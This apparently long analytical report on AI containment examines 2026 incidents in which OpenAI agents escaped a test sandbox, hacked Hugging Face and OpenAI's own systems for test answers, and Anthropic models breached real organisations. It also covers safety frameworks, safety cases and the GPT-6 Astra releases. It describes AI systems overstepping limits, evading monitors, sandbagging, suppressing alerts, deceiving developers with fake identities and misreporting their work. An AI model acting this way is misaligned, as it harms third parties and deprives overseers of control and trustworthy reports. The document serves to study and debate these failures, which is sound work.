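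He wants to avoid the latter because such a system would keep changing, so people would have to contain and align it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". Every company and government would have to succeed at this, and he says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how they could. Part of the difficulty is that small risks add up. If containment had a 1% chance of failing each year, independently of other years, it would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a century. Better methods could lower the yearly risk over time, but it would rise if the system improved faster than the methods.

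Suleyman argues on similar grounds that containment must come before alignment. If a contained system turns out to be misaligned, the restrictions limit the damage, whereas with an uncontained system, people's safety depends entirely on its alignment. A warning from Altman and Brockman, reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), gives this view some support. They say that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

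The claim is convincing as advice about order, and OpenAI's stages broadly follow it by starting with isolation. But containment cannot replace alignment later on, because a system has to affect the world to be useful. When a doctor follows a medical system's advice, for example, the system affects patients even if it is isolated. Suleyman wants systems to be both contained and aligned, and calls these "basics". After the Hugging Face attack, he said that controlling such systems would be "a really, really big challenge", according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. He added that an AI that believes it has rights would be much harder to turn off, which is why he criticises Anthropic for treating the moral status of its model Claude as an open question.

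Suleyman's best example of a limited system is medical. Microsoft's MAI-DxO solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors reached about 20% at most, by his account. This is better evidence that a system can be extremely useful within one field than that the system is narrow. Suleyman calls MAI-DxO an "orchestrator", software that coordinates other AI models. If those models are general ones, only the software built around them confines the product to medicine, and someone who obtained the models could use them for anything.

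A developer could instead train a model that has no dangerous abilities outside its field. This would build containment into the model itself, so it would hold up much better if the model were stolen. It may be hard to do for the most ambitious uses. Suleyman wants a medical system to plan and predict in working hospitals as well as diagnose, and his proposed AI companion would span many domains, helping everyone learn, act and be productive. A narrow system can also be dangerous within its field, since one that knew only virology could still help someone make a weapon. Limiting a system's purpose therefore does more to prevent a loss of control than to prevent misuse.

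Suleyman hopes to keep "almost all the benefits of AI", but he does not estimate how much would be lost under the limits. Specialised systems would miss discoveries that depend on combining distant fields. Restrictions on autonomy would slow the work, since a system that must wait for a person's approval can do little overnight, and 10,000 agents could not work together on a mathematical problem if each needed permission for every step. Suleyman also concedes that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, so a company that is alone in accepting these limits risks losing customers to competitors that do not.

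## Where containment has failed

Premise 3 in the case for containment is that restrictions can make a worst-case outcome unlikely enough. In 2026 restrictions failed at several companies, often while staff were testing whether models could break into computers. None of the known failures was a worst case, but they are the best evidence so far of how containment works in practice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

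In July 2026 OpenAI was running a very difficult test in which models had to exploit software flaws. The models were not allowed to use the internet, but about 700 agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran without many of the safeguards in the versions that customers use.

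Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs, according to a legal complaint described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

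The agents also broke into OpenAI. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, and gained administrator control of part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, through an alert about its own systems, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The attack on Hugging Face had ended about six days earlier, and Hugging Face had already announced it.

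The agents were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but their reasoning showed that they expected the grading program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

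OpenAI paused some training, quarantined the research model, and built stricter isolation. It extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can restart it, and began training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

### Anthropic's and Meta's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected. Each test was a hacking exercise against a fictional target, and the instructions told the model that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and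 Irregular, an outside firm that provided the test environment.

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's working data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the target was real, and it carried on.
- Malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. Early on, the model reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
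- An unreleased research model compromised one company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it saw the first signs. It then promised to monitor test records continuously and check outside firms more strictly. Meta reported a similar case, which also involved testing by Irregular, according to SecurityWeek.

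### What has come to light since

More incidents became public in the autumn, many of which predated the attack on Hugging Face. From 24 May, OpenAI agents wrote messages to one another on a German wiki, and when a moderator began deleting them in June, backup pages appeared. According to SiliconANGLE, the editing stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's network first browsed the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). The company said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and reported it in research publications.

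By mid-October OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents, the latest from 6 October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one incident, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first rejected its request. In another, a model made a payment with somebody else's cryptocurrency. OpenAI's changes in response included blocking models from the live internet during training and testing. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

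On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. No court has yet tested his allegations. According to the complaint, an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Five days later the company announced its September pause.

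IBTimes UK adds that the complaint cites incidents involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation. It also says that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but had publicly reported 27. Not all of these were successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

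| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | April (earliest) | 23–24 July | About three months |
| German wiki | 24 May | By 21 June, judging by visits from OpenAI's network | About four weeks |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | More than two months |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | 19–20 July | About ten days |
| Escape during training | 20 September | 20 September | Minutes, according to California |

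### Three causes, and which of them better operation can cure

Anthropic's incidents happened because people misconfigured the barrier and left a connection to the internet open. The models did not find a new flaw in it. Staff can prevent most such errors by checking every connection before a test and watching the records while it runs. Some errors will still occur, as they do in biological laboratories that have had decades to improve their procedures.

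OpenAI's agents were more capable than the barrier's designers had assumed. The company had tested its closed environment but left the models a narrow route for installing software. Gold (2026) explains in *What went wrong* that the agents used this route to reach the internet by exploiting flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service by 8 July, but agents were back on the internet the same day.

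Two experts quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* disagree about how to classify this failure. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos thinks the barriers were insufficient for the model and that OpenAI should have tested it on computers with no internet connection. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thinks OpenAI was "maybe a little sloppy". Both can be right, since a more careful operator would have removed the route altogether. But when a system needs some connection to be useful, operators can fix only the flaws they know about, and a stronger model will find more of the unknown ones. More careful operation is therefore only a partial solution, and it helps least after release.

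OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed forbidden internet access, but the managers who dealt with an outage in July did not understand what this meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. According to the complaint, OpenAI thought the activity was part of the evaluation. The mistake is understandable, because a model taking a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses.

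Missed warnings are the easiest of the three to fix. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But knowing about a weakness doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. Employees had warned OpenAI's leadership about weak internal security for years, according to Mediafax's summary of a Reuters investigation, *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

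An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. In August, OpenAI had published a 30-minute rule for serious alerts. If the rule covered the alert of 20 September, the further two hours were four times the limit. The 35-second stop that OpenAI has since described would not have shortened the delay much, because it is timed from when somebody gives the order.

Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. According to the complaint described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports of its findings. Companies that use AI to monitor other AI therefore have to contain the monitoring models too.

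The agents pushed against the barriers in the first place partly because OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent copied the program it was meant to recreate and received a high score. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A flawed barrier is much safer around a model that rarely tries to get through it. But companies often remove the usual safeguards to find out what a model can do, and then only the barrier is left to contain it.

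### A mathematical argument that containment is impossible

If containment were impossible in principle, better operation could only postpone its failure. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) tries to show that it is impossible. The paper starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. The paper then shows that a perfect detector of harm would provide such a procedure.

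1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm(R, D) always determines correctly whether running program R on input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates and has no contact with the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), which runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops. In symbols, Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE ⇔ T halts on I.
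5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

The paper calls a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy must detect harm perfectly, so containment in this sense is impossible for machines that can run any program.

The proof is valid, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can get every program right, but correct answers about particular programs are still possible. For example, a program that prints one word and stops clearly will not run forever, and engineers already verify restricted programs for uses such as train scheduling.

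The proof also allows for a cautious procedure that blocks every program it cannot show to be harmless. This would let no harm through, but it would also block many harmless programs, and we would lose their benefits. Time limits also help, because if the computer stops every program after a million steps, anyone can learn whether T finishes within the limit by running it. Step 2 relies on the assumption that a program with no contact with the world cannot hurt anyone, so the proof can hardly count against isolation itself.

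Alfonseca and colleagues answer that restricted programs would be of little use, because a superintelligence needs information about the state of the world to help with problems like epidemics and poverty. This is a good objection to restrictions that make a system useless, but it concerns how useful a contained system would be, not whether containment is possible. They also acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not start a nuclear war, though they doubt that such practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. The theorem is a good argument against promising certainty about every possible system. But advocates of containment need to show only that catastrophe is unlikely, and the record of actual systems is more informative about that.

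### Two readings of the record

The reassuring reading is that the breaches were limited and the companies found and corrected them. Hugging Face detected no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI lost no customer data. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* treats the incidents mostly as software doing what people had set it up to do, and advises businesses to check their settings repeatedly. Anthropic expresses "cautious optimism" because its newest model was the one that stopped, though it warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. The shorter delay in September also fits this reading, if California's account is right.

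The alarming interpretation is that barriers are already failing against systems much weaker than those to come. The repair of 8 July lasted less than a day, and an agent escaped again in September after weeks of work to strengthen the barriers. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. In July, thezvi welcomed OpenAI's other new safeguards as one layer of defence, but he called a model's readiness to get around its restrictions to finish a task "the most classic alignment failure of all".

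The limited harm is weaker evidence for containment than it seems, because it mainly reflects what the agents were trying to do. Once they had full control of a server, they looked for test answers. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have done far more damage.

The alarming reading also has a weakness, because the summer's failures did not test containment at its best. OpenAI had left its main monitoring off and a route open, and Anthropic had not checked its connections. In the escape of 20 September, which is a fairer test, the barrier failed and the response was slow, but detection apparently worked. One case is too few to judge the stricter regime, but it shows that the first round of repairs was not enough.

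### What the incidents cannot show

Nobody can calculate a reliable failure rate from these cases, because undetected breaches leave no record. Anthropic's figures come to about one breach in every 23,500 runs, but they include only the breaches its investigators recognised. Anthropic might not have looked when it did without OpenAI's disclosure, and the organisations it contacted had not noticed the breaches themselves. Both developers and victims may have missed other breaches.

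The number of disclosed incidents is also a poor way to compare companies. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not, so a long list may reflect good monitoring, bad containment or both. Outside reviews only partly solve this problem. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face attack. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the later break-in at OpenAI.

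The absence of a worst-case outcome so far is weak evidence too. Even if the chance of one were 1 in 20 each year, 95% of years would pass without one.

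## How a developer earns permission to take the next step

Without a reliable failure rate for containment, a developer has to use tests and argument to decide whether to go on to the next model. The companies' safety frameworks set out how to make this decision. The developer measures a model's capabilities against a threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards, argues that they are sufficient and ideally has someone independent check the argument. The developer then proceeds or stops, and the procedure restricts development only if some findings would actually lead the developer to stop.

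### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of AI capability that could lead to severe harm. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Ability | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice with basic training to make a known biological or chemical weapon | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help |
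| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or invents and executes new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or speeds up progress to five times its 2024 rate for several months |

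Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or ask for stricter conditions. OpenAI's top management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Outsiders test the model only if OpenAI thinks this is warranted and feasible.

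OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers it can measure. It has none for a model's tendency to sabotage safeguards or deliberately do badly on tests, although either could make the other tests worthless. OpenAI may assume a cautious upper limit on a model's ability instead of relying on its test results, but only if it notices that the model is underperforming on purpose.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

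In 2025, OpenAI committed to stop further development at every Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strictest rule in the framework, but OpenAI writes the standard itself, so it also decides when it may start again.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy combined the AI Safety Levels with a promise to pause if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Such promises were normal at the time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR, compared three company policies and found that all of them set conditions for stopping development and deployment.

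By 2025 Anthropic also had a provision for misaligned models. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes it as requiring an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk decisions go to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Google DeepMind and OpenAI rely on internal councils.

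Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, withdrew the promise to pause and relies on plans for safety work and reports on risk. A report can be more informative than a fixed rule because it can address dangers nobody foresaw when writing the rule, but it restrains the developer only if somebody can reject it.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a more demanding kind of report. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI companies, which should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

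The argument starts from one general claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Suppose a developer wants to show that releasing a model with strong hacking skills will not cause severe harm. It has to deal with people who misuse the model and with the possibility that the model attacks something on its own initiative. OpenAI's framework lists claims that could support each part:

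- Criminals cannot misuse the model, because it refuses to help them even when they try to trick it, or because monitors stop them in time, or because only trustworthy people have access.
- The model will not cause the harm itself, because it cannot carry out long tasks alone, or because it reliably follows instructions, or because its overseers or its lack of access would stop it.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the share of forbidden requests the model refuses when experts try to get around its training. This structure helps a critic find the weakest claim and ask what would happen if it were false.

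The easiest safety claim to defend is that a model is too weak to do serious harm. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Once a model is strong enough to do serious harm, the developer has to rely on claims about alignment and monitoring, which are much harder to establish.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety practices for reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns by trial and reward. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating and would keep records that nobody can alter. They would also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further progress if that rate exceeded a set level. The programs that grade the model's work would not see its written reasoning, because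 a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this work. It acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. OpenAI reported in its account of managing frontier risk that by November it had introduced safety cases in some form and was requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. This is better than checking models only before release, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face from a test inside the company.

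### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

The Critical threshold was first tested in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold for cybersecurity. The company had already paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was right to act before it had proof, because waiting would have left a possibly Critical model under weaker protection.

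Further tests confirmed the suspicion. Astra scored 100% on a test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment, Astra created a file that, when opened in a well-protected browser, gave it control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released the restricted version two days later.

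It is less clear whether OpenAI had kept to its own rule. It had paused some training for two weeks and then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. In its post on Astra, OpenAI says that safeguards at this level must "robustly" prevent misuse and "rapidly" detect and contain misaligned actions, but gives no figure for how often they may fail. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), and by then it already suspected that Astra had reached that level.

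OpenAI's case for release had to cover both misuse and misalignment. On misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 got past the model's own refusals, and the classifiers and investigators had to deal with those. To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave both models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack, along with an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

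The evidence on monitoring was less favourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. When instructed to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI saw this behaviour mainly when it asked for it, and Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, the result weakens the procedure, because a company cannot correct for underperformance it doesn't notice. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it would not tolerate a further decline without new ways to check alignment.

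Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. This caution applies to OpenAI's test, which observed zero failures.

### What outside testers concluded about Astra

Outside testers mostly agreed with OpenAI about how capable Astra was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an attack that ran code on the server. Irregular's test environments were involved in Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, but that casts little doubt on this finding, because the software's maintainers can check it.

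The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result supports the Critical rating but does not establish that Astra could break into any well-defended company.

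AISI's findings on alignment were much less reassuring. Before the release, it ran simulations in which a model had a security task and some of the surrounding software was off limits. Astra completed an attack on the supply chain, the outside code that other programs depend on, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI made the limits explicit in the instructions.

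Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Astra was its most aligned model to date. Skill may explain part of the difference, since a weaker model that attempts the same attack is less likely to complete it. The choice of tests probably matters too, because OpenAI based its test on a failure it already knew about and had worked to prevent, whereas AISI's simulations involved a different kind of forbidden attack. A model can learn to avoid one without learning to avoid the other. AISI considers detecting entirely new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem.

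AISI's results may overstate how freely Astra would attack on the real internet, because Astra may have noticed the simulation. Understating the risk is more dangerous in a test used to decide whether a company may release a model, and this could happen if the model recognises the test and behaves well until it has passed.

AISI also switched off Astra's safeguards in both sets of tests. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it gives little evidence about whether the safeguards work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI had previously tried to check GPT-5.5's safeguards but could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that they worked. For Astra, there was strong independent evidence that the model was dangerous, but the main published figures for its safeguards came from OpenAI.

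### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI did stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

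This is good evidence that a safety framework can change a company's decision. OpenAI gave up a product it had been planning to sell, and its tests found the problems before the public did. But the decision may have been easier than it looks, because OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to make it. A model that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a danger, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. A harder test of a framework would be whether it leads a company to give up a model that customers love but that might be catastrophic.

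OpenAI also judged GPT-6.1 Astra partly by comparing it with GPT-6 Astra. Such comparisons can catch a decline, but they don't establish that a model is safe enough. If each model is twice as capable of causing harm as the last and only slightly less inclined to do so, every model could pass while the danger grows. OpenAI planned to train further models from the same base, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* from TRT Haber.

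### The objection from the AI Futures Project

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) thinks safety cases should not decide how fast AI development goes. He considers a regime in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will neither cause harm nor escape human control, and must stop if it fails.

His main objection is again that nobody can assess such models reliably. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors to give in to the heavy pressure to let progress continue, and without a clear standard they might also favour some companies over others.

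The Astra decision gives this objection some support. OpenAI had extensive evidence but had to admit that the model could evade its monitors and that good test results did not establish reliability. It is unclear how an auditor should have weighed the evidence against these limitations. GPT-6.1 Astra is also a partial counterexample, because an imperfect assessment was enough to stop it, and tests can show that one model is unsafe even if they can't establish that another is safe.

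The effect of an audit therefore depends largely on who has the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. If auditors must approve a model unless they can show that it is dangerous, they will miss dangers that nobody knows how to test for. If the developer must show that the model is safe, and nobody knows how to, a strict auditor has to refuse, which in effect bans sufficiently capable models. The EK3 requirement similarly kept primate DNA out of P3 laboratories in 1977.

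Westover adds that there are dangers besides deployment. Even if auditors could always tell whether releasing a particular model would cause direct harm, a foreign government could steal the methods for building it and use them without any safeguards. Companies might also release fewer models and run fewer risky tests to avoid trouble, which would leave the public less aware of what AI can do. These objections are strong against checking models only at release and weaker against safety cases that also cover training, internal use and security, although even those safety cases may not protect research ideas from theft.

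He compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. In AI, the brakes include security measures that take months to build and international agreements that are hard to reach at the last minute. A company that slows down now also gives other countries better evidence of its sincerity than one that promises to stop later.

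Recent experience suggests that models can reach the next capability threshold quickly. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and rated Astra Critical less than seven months later. TRT Haber reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected its latest series of tests to last much longer before models beat it. The median cost of getting through Zero Energy was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later.

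A lower threshold would leave more time to slow down, but someone would have to set it without knowing how fast capabilities will grow. Westover would rather start pacing immediately with simple limits, such as a waiting period before developers may use new models for AI research, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. He accepts that risk assessments should inform the pace, and concedes that a regime based on safety cases could instead stop development for too long.

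### Outside checks and the power to refuse

Defenders of the procedure can answer some of this by having someone other than the developer make the decision. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would see much more than an outsider who receives a model shortly before release. They could read training records and watch the model do ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. They could also check that a company releases the same safeguards it tested, which AISI could not do for GPT-5.5. In June an evaluator inside OpenAI might have questioned the decision to continue the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

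An evaluator who can only write reports may be ignored, as OpenAI's own employees were when they warned about security. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also limit their access or ask them to leave. Mandatory audits would prevent this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses its legal duties and covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act. The company's Preparedness Framework goes beyond current legal requirements and is therefore easier to change.

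A government agency could also have the power to block a training run or release. That would address the conflict of interest better than anything else, because officials would not lose revenue by refusing permission. They face other pressures, such as fear of falling behind China, and would also need a standard for deciding when to refuse. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Its standards could make decisions more consistent, but the same companies that have to meet them would have founded the body.

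### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Brockman's essay of November 2026 also proposes requiring a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a fixed level of general capability, whether or not anyone has found a specific danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that these limits would be part of shared safety standards, so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. Society would decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

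This is a partial answer to the cliff analogy, since a general limit could stop development well before testers find a catastrophic ability. It requires a measure of general capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity in combination with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N pieces is

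exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4, so lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity is harder to game than an exam with a few hundred questions, but it has serious drawbacks as a legal limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable by having it reason for longer. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders cannot verify the figures because OpenAI calculated them with internal code. Perplexity also does not measure specific dangerous abilities, such as those OpenAI found in Astra through hacking tests.

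OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. That choice is sensible, but demanding for OpenAI, which released Astra after finding it harder to monitor than Sol. The essay does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

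## What containment costs and how much time it buys

Every delay or refusal under these procedures has drawbacks, often for people who did not make the decision.

| Cost | Who bears it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed benefits | The public, above all people who need a treatment that does not exist yet | Anthropic put the general release of new frontier models on hold |
| Lost revenue | The company and its shareholders | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
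| Lost lead over rivals | The company, and its country if the rival is foreign | Anthropic held back its model Mythos for about four months |
| Delayed safety research | Everyone whose safety depends on the results | OpenAI had to move safety work to more secure computers |

### Delayed benefits

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan list new cures and abundant robotic labour among the benefits more advanced AI could bring. Their organisation, the Institute for Progress, also lists faster economic growth. Even a short delay could lead to many deaths. If a stronger model would find a treatment that saves 1,000 people a month, and testing the treatment would take equally long whenever it was found, each month's delay to the model would lead to 1,000 more deaths.

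The usual reply is that people would keep the AI they already have. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, everyone could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and businesses would keep finding new uses for them. The charity believes today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy.

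The benefits of AI might even spread faster during a slowdown. The Institute for Progress proposes that, if automated AI research became too dangerous, the government should encourage companies to move staff and computing power into serving customers and building applications, or into making further automation safer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say any intervention should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.

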